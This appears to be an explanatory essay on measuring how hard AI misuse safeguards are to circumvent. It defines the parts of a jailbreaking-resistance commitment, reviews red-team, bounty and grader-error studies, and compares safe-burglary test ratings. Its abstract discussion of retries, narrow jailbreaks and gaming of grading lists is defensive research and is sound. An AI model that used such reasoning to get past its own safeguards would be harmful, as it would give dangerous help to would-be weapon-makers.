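# Measuring whether AI misuse safeguards are hard to reliably and sustainably circumvent

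## The commitment and what its words leave open

Developers of large AI models add safeguards meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, such as help with making a biological weapon. Some users try to get around these safeguards, and developers pay researchers to do the same so that they find the weak points first. Since the safeguards can fail, the practical question is how hard they are to circumvent, and in what units that difficulty could be measured.

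Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers of dangerously capable models make "a strong case that these measures are difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The policy is a voluntary framework in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explains how it manages catastrophic risks. It gives no numbers for "difficult", "reliably" or "sustainably", so anyone who wants to check such a case must first decide what to count.

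### Safeguards, jailbreaks and red teams

Safeguards act at several points. Refusal training teaches the main model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, screen what users type and what the main model writes, and can cut an answer off midway. Monitoring checks conversations afterwards, more slowly and thoroughly, and staff can then ban an account. Anthropic's policy page (2026) gives a plan from October 2024 with four layers: access controls that tailor protection to the user, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a procedure for finding and fixing whatever got through. An attacker can beat one layer and still face the next, so testing a single layer may show little about the whole system.

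A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get help that its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a small class of requests. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". A weapons project raises many questions, so an attacker with only narrow jailbreaks has to find a new one every time the subject changes. Once one skilled person finds a universal jailbreak, hundreds of unskilled people can copy it. Anthropic says in the policy's changelog that the threat behind its rules on weapons is large numbers of users with access to unguarded models, and that it considers a universal jailbreak more likely to lead to this than theft of the model.

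Red teams are people or programs employed to attack a system so that its developer can measure and fix the weaknesses. Many developers also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. This work is becoming automated. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. Red teams supply much of the evidence about how hard safeguards are to circumvent, and what they find depends heavily on who attacks, for how long and with what access.

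### What Anthropic wrote

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. Its central part is a table with capability levels in the left column, Anthropic's own plans in the middle, and the company's recommendations for the whole industry on the right. The phrase about jailbreaking is in the right column, in the row for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons. That row covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

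For such models, Anthropic wants a developer to argue that neither use of the product nor theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would significantly raise the chance that a lone user or a fairly small team causes a catastrophe. Researchers call such an increase uplift. Anthropic says this argument "will likely require" resistance to jailbreaking, along with precautions against theft, but as a means of limiting uplift. So even a jailbreak that works reliably would hardly weaken the argument if its output were no more useful than a library book.

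The phrase is part of a recommendation, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The company expects to meet the criteria for this row continuously, but it declines to "make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It does promise outright to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. That promise sets a fixed standard, but one based on an older product rather than on attackers.

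The phrase also covers more than refusals. The developer may rely on restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" on measures for quickly detecting and acting on violations of its usage rules. Read literally, this wording would allow a developer to let a dangerous answer through if it caught the user soon enough. A success rate would then be a poor measure of the safeguard, whose effectiveness would depend almost entirely on how long the user kept getting answers before someone stepped in. Anthropic's plan includes both kinds of protection, so the "or" matters mainly for other companies that might adopt the wording.

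Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The company publishes its reasoning every three to six months in documents such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Outside review is required only in some circumstances, chiefly when a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge this kind of reasoning across the industry, and it concedes that parties may differ widely on what counts as good mitigation. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the same red-team results show that the safeguards were "difficult" to circumvent, and the commitment's wording would not settle the disagreement.

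### From "consistently" to "reliably, sustainably"

The earliest version was in some respects the most specific. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to deploying a model of this class only after world-class experts had attacked it and failed to extract information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. It expected this to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each topic. It also committed to repairing newly discovered jailbreaks promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. By that standard, if a weapon would take four weeks to build with the model's help, the repair would have to come within two. These figures were rough, and the repair time rested on an estimate that nobody could check directly, but an auditor could still compare them with a log.

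Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, replaced both figures with a deployment standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the company's name for the protections that more dangerous models needed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the same standard, and two of the standard's seven criteria are forerunners of the present phrase. The red-teaming criterion required Anthropic to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools. The rapid remediation criterion required it to show that it would find and repair jailbreaks "promptly enough" to keep the system from meaningfully increasing that ability.

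Anthropic explains in a footnote that it set no number of hours, level of access or pass mark for "consistently" because a principled pass mark would depend on other factors, such as the quality of monitoring and the speed of response. This is reasonable up to a point, since a safeguard that breaks after ten hours of work may be acceptable if it is repaired within an hour but unacceptable if repair takes a month. But that dependence is a reason to state the pass mark and the assumed response time together, and Anthropic stated neither. Anthropic also warns in the footnote that such tests may be impossible to pass once a developer has released a model's weights, because users can probably train the safeguards away. Measures of jailbreak difficulty are therefore most meaningful for models that developers run on their own systems and offer only through a product.

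Anthropic applied the standard to itself in May 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, argues that the company's safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons met the standard.

The words "reliably, sustainably circumvent" first appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, and they have not changed since. Version 2.2 required the company to restrict deployment if it could not make the required showing, but since version 3.0 the same subject has appeared among recommendations to the industry. Red-teaming and rapid repair used to be separate, compulsory criteria, and the newer text replaces them with a single phrase containing "and/or". "Reliably" appears to replace "consistently", but "sustainably" has no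 direct equivalent in the older text. The closest is the criterion on repair, which concerned how quickly the developer responded, whereas "sustainably" concerns whether an attacker can sustain a circumvention.

### Comparable wording elsewhere

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) leaves similar gaps. Under it, the company can argue that malicious users cannot obtain a dangerous capability because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks, or that monitoring will stop them within an acceptable time, before they do harm on an unacceptable scale. The framework lists red-team success relative to the resources spent as one possible measure, which comes close to a unit of difficulty, but it sets no pass mark. This wording may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the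 framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyberattack capability. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed the model at that level, the first it had put there, and wrote that the model needed stronger safeguards.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, provides for a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) that includes an assessment of how robust the safeguards are. A governance body inside the company then decides whether the case is adequate. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter undertake to make their mitigations "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code gives jailbreaking as an example of such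 pressure. "Acceptable", "adequate" and "sufficiently" all leave whoever makes the judgement to decide how much robustness is enough, so a measure that gave a definite meaning to Anthropic's "reliably" and "sustainably" would be useful well beyond one company.

### Taking the phrase apart

Whether a jailbreak is "difficult" depends on who is attempting it. If finding one takes $50,000 worth of specialists' time, most students working alone could not afford it, but a funded weapons programme easily could. The developer therefore has to specify the attacker before anyone can judge difficulty, and Anthropic names different attackers in different rows of its table. In the row for non-novel weapons, they are individuals and relatively small teams. The next row covers novel weapons with the potential for harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and there even "well-resourced and -staffed" attackers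 should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. In a later row, for models that can automate AI research, Anthropic includes teams backed by top-tier states.

In the novel-weapons row, Anthropic uses "reliably" but omits "sustainably". It may have thought a well-funded team could do enough damage with brief access, or it may have left the word out of a shorter sentence without meaning anything by it. Anthropic expects to continuously meet the recommendations for non-novel weapons, which concern individuals and small teams, but it makes no such prediction for novel weapons, where the recommendation concerns attackers with millions of dollars. For novel weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 ones to more uses of the model, and to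 work with policymakers on early detection.

To judge "reliably", an assessor needs a success rate, and so must decide what counts as a trial and what counts as a success. A jailbreak might work on nine requests in ten, or on every request about one subject and none about another. It might produce answers that read well but are wrong. An assessor cannot determine from the word alone which of these matters, or how high the rate must be before the attacker's access counts as reliable.

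"Sustainably" is harder to interpret because it has two reasonable meanings. It could mean that the same jailbreak keeps working after the developer tries to fix the flaw (a lasting method), or that the attacker can keep getting help for as long as a project needs, using any succession of methods (lasting access).

An invented case shows how far apart they can lie. A developer closes every jailbreak two days after its first use, and no closed jailbreak ever works again. A small team needs three days of searching to find each new one. Its project requires 20 days of the model's help, spread over two months. On the lasting-method reading the safeguard passes easily, since nothing survives longer than two days. But the team's life runs in cycles of five days, three without access and two with it. If S is the time it takes to find a jailbreak and L the time the developer takes to close it, the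 share of days with access is

L / (S + L) = 2 / (3 + 2) = 40%.

Over 60 days that comes to 24 days of help, four more than the project needs, so the safeguard fails on the lasting-access reading. A team that kept searching while it used its current jailbreak would have access two days out of every three. The two readings can also disagree in the opposite direction. A jailbreak may go unrepaired for months, but if monitoring locks out each user after a few answers and identity checks keep that user from coming back, nobody has lasting access even though the method still works.

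The policy seems better read as referring to lasting access than to a lasting method. Anthropic writes of circumventing "these measures" without mentioning a particular method, and its underlying concern is whether people become more likely to cause a catastrophe. Help is equally useful to a weapon-maker whether it came through one jailbreak or twelve. Still, a lasting method matters a good deal for the attackers in the row for non-novel weapons. Many of them could not find their own jailbreak and would have to copy one, so they would lose access when it stopped working, at least until someone published another.

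With the attacker named, an assessor needs five quantities to put the phrase to the test:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of test requests on which a given jailbreak gets the harmful help that the attacker asked for. It gives content to "reliably".
- **Time to breach** is the working time that a stated kind of attacker needs to find a jailbreak that meets a stated success threshold. It is one measure of "difficult", and it is the S in the invented case.
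- **Cost to attack** is the expected money that the attacker spends to find such a jailbreak, with a statement of which items the figure includes. It measures "difficult" in a unit that an assessor can compare with the attacker's budget.
- **Response latency** is the time from the first working use of a jailbreak to its closure, made up of the time to detect it and the time to repair it. It is the L in the invented case, and it bears on "sustainably" under both readings.
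- **Repeat exploitability** is how cheaply an attacker regains access after a repair, whether by varying the old jailbreak or by finding another. A cheap variation points to a lasting method, and a cheap replacement of any kind to lasting access.

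## What counts as a reliable circumvention

How long a safeguard takes to breach depends on what the assessor counts as a breach. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to get past a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers and obtain answers to ten weapons-related questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, counted 113 reported jailbreaks. Nine obtained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. None obtained all ten answers at that level, and none obtained more than five in full detail. An assessor who requires seven answers with half the detail therefore has nine breaches to time, while one who requires all ten has none. For the second assessor, the result is censored: the test ended before any breach, so it gives only a lower bound on difficulty.

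*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among patients in general. The tester has to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the sample represents, what the attacker may know and use, and how to combine the results of several attempts at one request. If two studies differ on any of these, their rates may measure different things, so a safeguard that lets through 40% of attacks in one study is not necessarily stronger than one that lets through 65% in another.

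### Which requests to test

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, made these choices explicit in July 2026, when it tried 1,500 prepared jailbreaks on the flagship models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattack. Half come from DeepHarm, a collection of technical requests that state no bad intent but seek information with little legitimate use. Two outside specialists rated each DeepHarm request. The other half, from a collection called Propensity, are less technical and make the harmful purpose plain. To count as universal in a domain, a jailbreak has to succeed on 54 of the 72 requests, so success on one collection alone is not enough.

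The same safeguard can produce very different results depending on which requests are tested. In Anthropic's bounty, only four reports included answers to the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 included answers to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing the questions that an attacker would need answered. This is difficult because specialists do not always agree on what is harmful. FAR.AI's reviewers disagreed most over chemistry and explosives, where a dangerous procedure may also have an ordinary industrial use.

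A tester also needs to know which requests the model answers without a jailbreak. FAR.AI sent every request ten times in plain form and counted it as answered if any reply passed its graders. Nearly all the counts were zero or close to zero, but one model answered 7 of the 36 DeepHarm requests on radiological and nuclear topics. A tester learns little about a jailbreak when it succeeds on those seven.

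### How to grade an answer

The crudest way to grade an answer is to search it for refusal phrases and count it as a success if there are none. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models and graded the answers in three ways. One family of attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase search, but in only 2.7% according to an AI grader that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers just restated the request. The AI grader was not always the strictest, since it gave another attack a success rate of 37.3% and the third method gave that attack 0%.

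FAR.AI scored each answer from 0 to 1 with three automated graders. The first measures how fully the answer complies with the harmful request, the second whether it addresses the attacker's actual goal, and the third how many items it contains from a list of harmful details. To pass, an answer must score at least 0.75 on compliance, 0.75 on relevance and 0.5 on the list. The cut-off for the list is lower because the lists include more than any one answer would need. FAR.AI compiled them from the answers of another AI model whose safeguards it had bypassed, and it did not directly check whether the answers it graded were accurate. A fluent answer that includes the expected details could therefore pass despite a critical mistake.

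Red teams can also exploit lists of this kind. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants in the bounty mainly exploited the grading. Some submitted very long answers that earned points through their length, and others asked milder versions of the questions. The researchers concluded that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

To find out how often its graders were wrong, FAR.AI had five members of its red team, who were experienced at attacking models but were not weapons specialists, label 600 answers by hand. The graders agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% of the answers. Of the 354 answers that people judged not to be jailbroken, the graders marked 8 as jailbroken, a false-positive rate of 2.3%. Of the 246 judged to be jailbroken, the graders missed 58, a false-negative rate of 23.6%. These figures follow a second, blind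 reading of the 84 answers on which grader and human had disagreed, which lowered the false-negative rate from 28.5%. FAR.AI did not reread the answers on which they had agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain uncorrected.

### What missed jailbreaks do to a claim of robustness

With these error rates, the graders are much more likely to overlook a jailbreak than to invent one. That suits someone who wants to prove that a model is weak, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to prove that it is strong. If a jailbreak truly works on a share p of requests, and the graders' errors fall at random, the share they record is on average

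0.764p + 0.023(1 − p).

A jailbreak's recorded success rate will, on average, reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak only if the jailbreak truly works on about 98% of requests. To catch jailbreaks that truly work on 75% of requests, the recorded threshold would have to be about 58%.

The graders missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks in biology (33%), compared with 11.4% in cyberattack. At that rate, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and would reach 54 of 72 in only about one test in twelve. This calculation assumes that the misses are spread evenly, which they probably are not, because the same test recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks against one model, Grok 4.3. Some jailbreaks presumably produce answers that are easier to recognise. Even so, finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence in biology than in cyberattack.

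Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but argue that this does not change how the models compare. That seems reasonable for models that were jailbroken often. For the most resistant models, the graders' miss rate is unknown. The labelled sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a real jailbreak in the final labels, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often the graders miss jailbreaks from these models. A developer who relies on a finding of no jailbreaks could have people read the answers that fell just short of being counted as jailbreaks, which would take much less work than labelling every answer.

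### What share must succeed

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably works on "the vast majority of queries" in a domain. They reason that non-experts usually cannot check scientific claims and would need help with most steps of a complex process. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cite this definition but word it as "a majority". Their own tests used eight questions and two thresholds. Against an older version of the classifiers, red teams found 13 jailbreaks that got answers to more than five questions at half the unguarded model's score, and only four of these got answers to all eight.

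*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as an automatic or trivially easy way to turn a question into a prompt that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. This definition sets the standard by response quality and doesn't specify a percentage of requests for which the jailbreak must work.

| Study | Requests | Quality required of each answer | Share required |
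|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 10 | Half the detail of an unguarded model, or similar detail | All 10 in the bounty |
| Clymer and colleagues | Representative of the path to harm | Same as unrestricted access | None stated |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 8 | Half the unguarded model's score | More than 5 for "high-risk", all 8 for universal |
| Timm and colleagues | 72 per domain | Pass marks from three graders | 75% |

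A jailbreak that got passable but noticeably poorer answers to every request would be universal under FAR.AI's definition but not under Clymer and colleagues' definition. A demanding definition of success favours the developer because fewer jailbreaks qualify and the first one takes longer to appear. Clymer and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they base their assessment on a curve of requests the red team fulfilled against time spent, rather than on a single event. Each answer earns between 0 and 1 according to how helpful it is compared with the unguarded model's.

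None of these studies derives its threshold from the needs of a particular attacker. FAR.AI says that a threshold as high as 75% keeps a few ambiguous requests from affecting its conclusions, which justifies a high threshold but not 75% in particular. If a project has ten steps and a jailbreak has an independent 75% chance of getting help with each, the chance of getting help with all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. At 90% per step, it is about 35%. An attacker who needs the model's help with every step would therefore usually fail with a 75% jailbreak, while one who could find the missing information in a library could manage with a much less reliable jailbreak.

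### How many trials establish the share

A jailbreak that works on 75% of a sample may do better or worse on other requests of the same kind. With 54 successes in 72 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 64% to 84%. The uncertainty is greater with fewer questions. If eight questions were a random sample from a domain, eight successes out of eight would support only the claim that the true rate is above about 69%.

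Timm and colleagues calculate how many trials an attacker would need to be confident that a jailbreak is reliable. Let τ be the threshold and δ the margin above it at which the attacker wants to be fairly sure of recognising a good jailbreak. The number of trials is

n = [ (z₁√(τ(1 − τ)) + z₂√((τ + δ)(1 − τ − δ))) / δ ]², rounded up.

Here z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates that the attacker will tolerate. FAR.AI's default settings are a threshold of 0.75 and a margin of 0.10. They allow a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak whose true rate is only 75%, which makes z₁ 1.645, and they require an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%, which makes z₂ 0.842. The terms in the bracket are then

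1.645 × 0.433 = 0.712 and 0.842 × 0.357 = 0.301.

Dividing their sum, 1.013, by the margin of 0.10 and squaring the result gives 102.6, so the attacker needs 103 trials. Halving the margin to 0.05 raises the number to 441.

A sample of 103 keeps false acceptances to 5% only if the pass mark is about 85 successes, or 82%. In their cost estimates, Timm and colleagues set the pass mark at 75% of the sample, or 78 successes, which a jailbreak with a true success rate of exactly 75% would reach nearly half the time. They mark down middling success rates before applying the test, but this only reduces the chance to a little over a third. Studies that use the sample size of 103 should therefore also use the stricter pass mark.

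The formula also assumes that trials are independent and equally likely to succeed. Sending one request 103 times would show how consistently a jailbreak works on that request, but not how many other requests it works on. Sending 103 different requests once each would measure that breadth, but any request that failed might have done so by bad luck or might always fail. "Reliably" could refer to consistency or breadth, and FAR.AI's 72 requests per domain mainly measure breadth.

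### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

A jailbreak is of limited use if it makes the model's answers much less accurate. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss without having to judge weapons advice. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then applied eight jailbreaks. They defined the jailbreak tax as (B − J) / B, where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it did not refuse.

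The tax, meaning the share of its accuracy that a model loses under an attack, was as high as 92%. LLaMA 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, but under the most damaging attack it lost 91% of that accuracy and solved only about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. The tax was not clearly related to how often an attack got past the refusals, so an attack's success rate did not indicate how good the answers were. Larger models did not have a lower tax in a comparison of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

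Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers, on five Claude models and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of putting the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku fell from 64.6% to 39.1% and Opus from 92.4% to 87.3%. Most of Opus's average loss came from the set on DNA cloning, and its loss on the other four sets averaged about 3.5%.

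The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the earlier one, the attacks that reduced accuracy most needed a second AI model to compose each prompt, and Zhu and colleagues tested none of that type. Choosing the best of ten phrasings would also tend to lower the measured loss of accuracy. But within the Claude family, the decline in this loss is large and fairly steady, and the strongest jailbreak reduced the best model's accuracy by only 2%. Cunningham and colleagues earlier found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another, so the loss still depends heavily on the jailbreak.

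The trend may not hold for longer work. In a preliminary experiment on multi-step biology tasks, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40%, though they had only roughly adapted the jailbreaks to such tasks. They also used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and most of their jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Even so, they seem right to advise developers not to count on jailbreaks to degrade answers, because jailbreaks tend to degrade the answers of better models less.

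Measuring a jailbreak's quality relative to the unguarded model can also understate how much it helps an attacker. On every set of questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 was on average more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no jailbreak. A jailbreak that loses a tenth of a very capable model's accuracy is not universal under Clymer and colleagues' definition, but it may give an attacker more help than full access to last year's model.

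### A 20% success rate with free retries

Suppose that a jailbreak works on one attempt in five. With a single attempt per request, it would succeed on about 14 of FAR.AI's 72 requests and fall far short of the threshold. But if the attacker can try again at no cost, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.2)ᵏ.

The same jailbreak has a 79% chance of working at least once in seven attempts and a 96% chance in fourteen, which is well above 75%. It might even meet Clymer and colleagues' definition, since a short program can repeat a prompt until it works.

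Whether retrying helps depends on how the failures are distributed across requests. If the jailbreak always works on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest, the average is still 20%, but retrying achieves nothing. Real results tend to lie between this case and one where all requests are equally hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses experiments in which researchers made many attempts at each harmful prompt. The average success rate kept rising, but in the long run more slowly than the formula predicts for equally hard requests. Retries can matter even without a jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 plain requests 100 times to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, half of the requests produced at least one answer that passed their AI grader.

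Attackers can also vary a jailbreak between attempts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single success rate is incomplete without the spread across the versions tested, and an attacker would keep the best version.

Each retry usually gives monitoring another chance to detect the attacker. Retries also help only if the attacker can recognise success. An attacker who gets four refusals and one good answer knows which to keep. If the four failures are confident but wrong answers, a novice has no way to choose among the five. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the most realistic test would penalise a red team heavily for submitting wrong information. Evaluations should therefore report a success rate together with the number of attempts allowed and whether the attacker could recognise a failure.

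### One narrow jailbreak for the missing step

Suppose an attacker's project has ten steps, and the attacker can already do nine of them. Jailbreak A gets help with those nine but fails on the tenth, while jailbreak B works only on the tenth. A has a success rate of 90% and would count as universal under most definitions, while B has a rate of 10% and counts as narrow. Yet only B is useful to this attacker, because it helps with the one step they can't already do. In FAR.AI's test, B might succeed on one request in 72, a rate of 1.4%.

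The usual definitions fail here because they assume a novice who needs help with almost everything. That assumption fits many of the people Anthropic's row for non-novel weapons is meant to cover, but someone with a science degree may be stuck at just one point. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to justify where a small number of requests is enough for serious harm. They also describe a scoring method that would partly fix the problem, in which the assessor sorts requests into categories by stage of the project and judges the red team by the category in which it fulfilled the fewest. Jailbreak A would then score zero, which is correct for an attacker who lacks the tenth step. Jailbreak B would also score zero, unless the assessor gave the attacker credit for the nine steps they can already complete.

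To catch both cases, an assessor has to report success separately for each step and mark the steps where attackers without the model usually fail. If a jailbreak works dependably on one of those steps, the assessor should report its time and cost separately, regardless of its average success rate on the other requests.

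## How safes, vaults and locks are rated by attack time

Once assessors have settled what counts as a breach, they can measure how long one takes. Testers of burglary-resistant safes have done this for decades, and they report the result as a number of minutes or a grade marked on the safe for buyers. Their method is an obvious model for AI safeguards, since finding a jailbreak also takes work. But it depends on conditions that suit steel safes, and in 2025 two researchers showed that a certificate can be badly misleading when a safe's lock is a small computer.

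### The minutes on a UL label

American safes are rated under UL 687, the *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* from UL, a company that tests and certifies products. The name of each class gives the means of attack and the attack's length in minutes. TL stands for tools, TRTL adds cutting torches, and TXTL adds explosives as well. UL (2009) listed ten classes. In some, testers attack only the door and front of the safe. An "X6" at the end of the name means they attack all six sides.

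| Class | Where testers attack | What they may use | Net working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Door and front | Hand tools, drills, pressure-applying devices | 15 minutes |
| TL-30 | Door and front | The same, plus abrasive wheels and power saws | 30 minutes |
| TRTL-30 | Door and front | Tools and cutting torches | 30 minutes |
| TXTL-60X6 | All six sides | Tools, torches and explosives | 60 minutes |

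Most of the tools are ordinary workshop equipment. AmSec's *AmVault TL 15 TL 30 High Security Safe Catalog* reproduces the TL-30 label, which lists carbide drills, portable electric tools and picking tools, among others, and specifies only "a moderate degree of protection". American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, a dealer's guide, says that two people carry out the attack in every TL test.

The testers succeed if they open the door or make a hole through it of six square inches, the area of a square about 6 cm on a side. A forum post, *UL testing process*, cites a former UL employee as saying that the hole need be only two square inches for the TXTL-60 class. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes three levels for gun safes, and the tests for the upper two both last ten minutes. At the highest level, the testers have better tools and need a hole only a third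 as large as at the level below, so a gun safe that survives has shown considerably more resistance in the same time.

The rating counts only net working time. Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* explains that "when the tool comes off the safe, the clock stops". This rule removes much of the variation caused by how often testing teams rest, change drill bits or stop to discuss the next step. It also makes the rating cautious, because a burglar has to rest and change bits too, and 30 minutes of net working time would therefore take longer in a real burglary.

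The time in a UL rating is a minimum. A TL-30 safe has withstood 30 minutes of attack, but the label doesn't show whether it would have lasted 31 minutes or three hours. AI testers would call this a censored result, and buyers accept it because they need only a lower bound. The rating also doesn't cover surfaces that nobody attacked. The maker of a TL-15 safe can meet the requirements for the body by building it from the equivalent of one-inch steel, so the 15 minutes apply only to attacks from the front.

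### A European score that counts noise and trouble

European testers convert the minutes into a score. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition of the European standard EN 1143-1, which defines the score as

V = (t × c) + B.

Here V is the resistance value, t is the total time in minutes that testers spend working on the safe with tools, c is the highest coefficient of any tool they use, and B is the sum of fixed "basic values" for all the tools. Testers round V up to a whole number of resistance units. One unit is the resistance to one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0.

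The coefficient represents noise, smoke, fumes and anything else that could draw attention to the burglary. It runs from 5 units per minute for light tools to 35 for the heaviest machines, which testers may use only on strongrooms and their doors. The basic value represents how hard it is to get a tool, carry it to the site and learn to use it well. A safe therefore scores highly if burglars need a long time, loud tools or equipment that is awkward to bring.

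Suppose that testers break fully into an invented safe in 16 minutes with a powerful electric hammer. The hammer has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25, and its chisel bit adds 4:

V = (16 × 10) + 25 + 4 = 189 units.

They then attack an undamaged part with a smaller hammer, which has a coefficient of 7.5 and a basic value of 11, and a bit that adds 3. This takes them 20 minutes:

V = (20 × 7.5) + 11 + 3 = 164 units.

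Grade IV requires 180 units for full entry and grade III requires 120. A safe is graded on its lowest score, so this one can reach only grade III, even though the attack that set its grade took four minutes longer. That attack scored lower because the smaller hammer makes less noise, and under this scoring system the advantage to a burglar outweighs the extra time.

The highest coefficient of any tool used applies to the whole attack, which can raise a safe's score. Ten minutes with a light hand tool followed by one minute with the powerful hammer count as 11 × 10 = 110 units, before basic values are added. If testers multiplied each tool's time by its own coefficient, the total would be (10 × 5) + (1 × 10) = 60. A team looking for the lowest score therefore has to consider whether a tool with a high coefficient saves enough time to be worth using.

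Testers score two sizes of entry. Partial access means a hole big enough for a small test block, such as a cylinder 125 mm across. Complete access means a hole about 350 mm across or an open door. Grade III requires 80 units for partial access and 120 for complete access. Grade V, which the Malaysian edition gives as the usual requirement for international banks and high-end jewellers, requires 180 and 270. An AI assessor could likewise set separate requirements for narrow and universal jailbreaks, instead of choosing one as the definition of a breach.

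The rules also push testers towards the worst case. The team studies the technical drawings, may try out attacks beforehand, and must choose the tools and plan it expects to give the lowest score. It disables optional features that would raise the score, such as time locks, but keeps any that would lower it. For two-handed hammering, the timekeeper counts blows and converts them to time at a fixed rate, so swinging faster doesn't change the score.

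Even so, the grade is less precise than the formula suggests. It can rest on as few as two attacks, one for each size of entry. BSI's *Secure storage units* (2019), the British publication of the next edition, warns that the results and their repeatability depend on the skill of the testing team. It adds that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the tests. The grade therefore probably understates how well a safe resists burglars, as long as they use the methods that the testers tried.

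### Why quiet entry gets the longest requirement

A spy may want to read government documents without taking them, so US government ratings for security containers distinguish three kinds of entry. Forced entry leaves obvious damage. Covert entry leaves traces that a user would miss but a qualified inspector would find. Surreptitious entry leaves no traces that the inspector could detect.

The DoD Lock Program, which advises on locks and containers for the US military, gives these figures for a Class 5 filing cabinet:

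| Kind of entry | Required resistance |
|---|---|
| Forced | 10 man-minutes |
| Covert | 30 man-minutes |
| Surreptitious | 20 man-hours |

The DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* gives the same three figures for the doors of walk-in vaults. A man-minute is one person working for one minute, so two people would reach the forced-entry requirement in five minutes. The requirement for surreptitious entry is 120 times as long as the one for forced entry.

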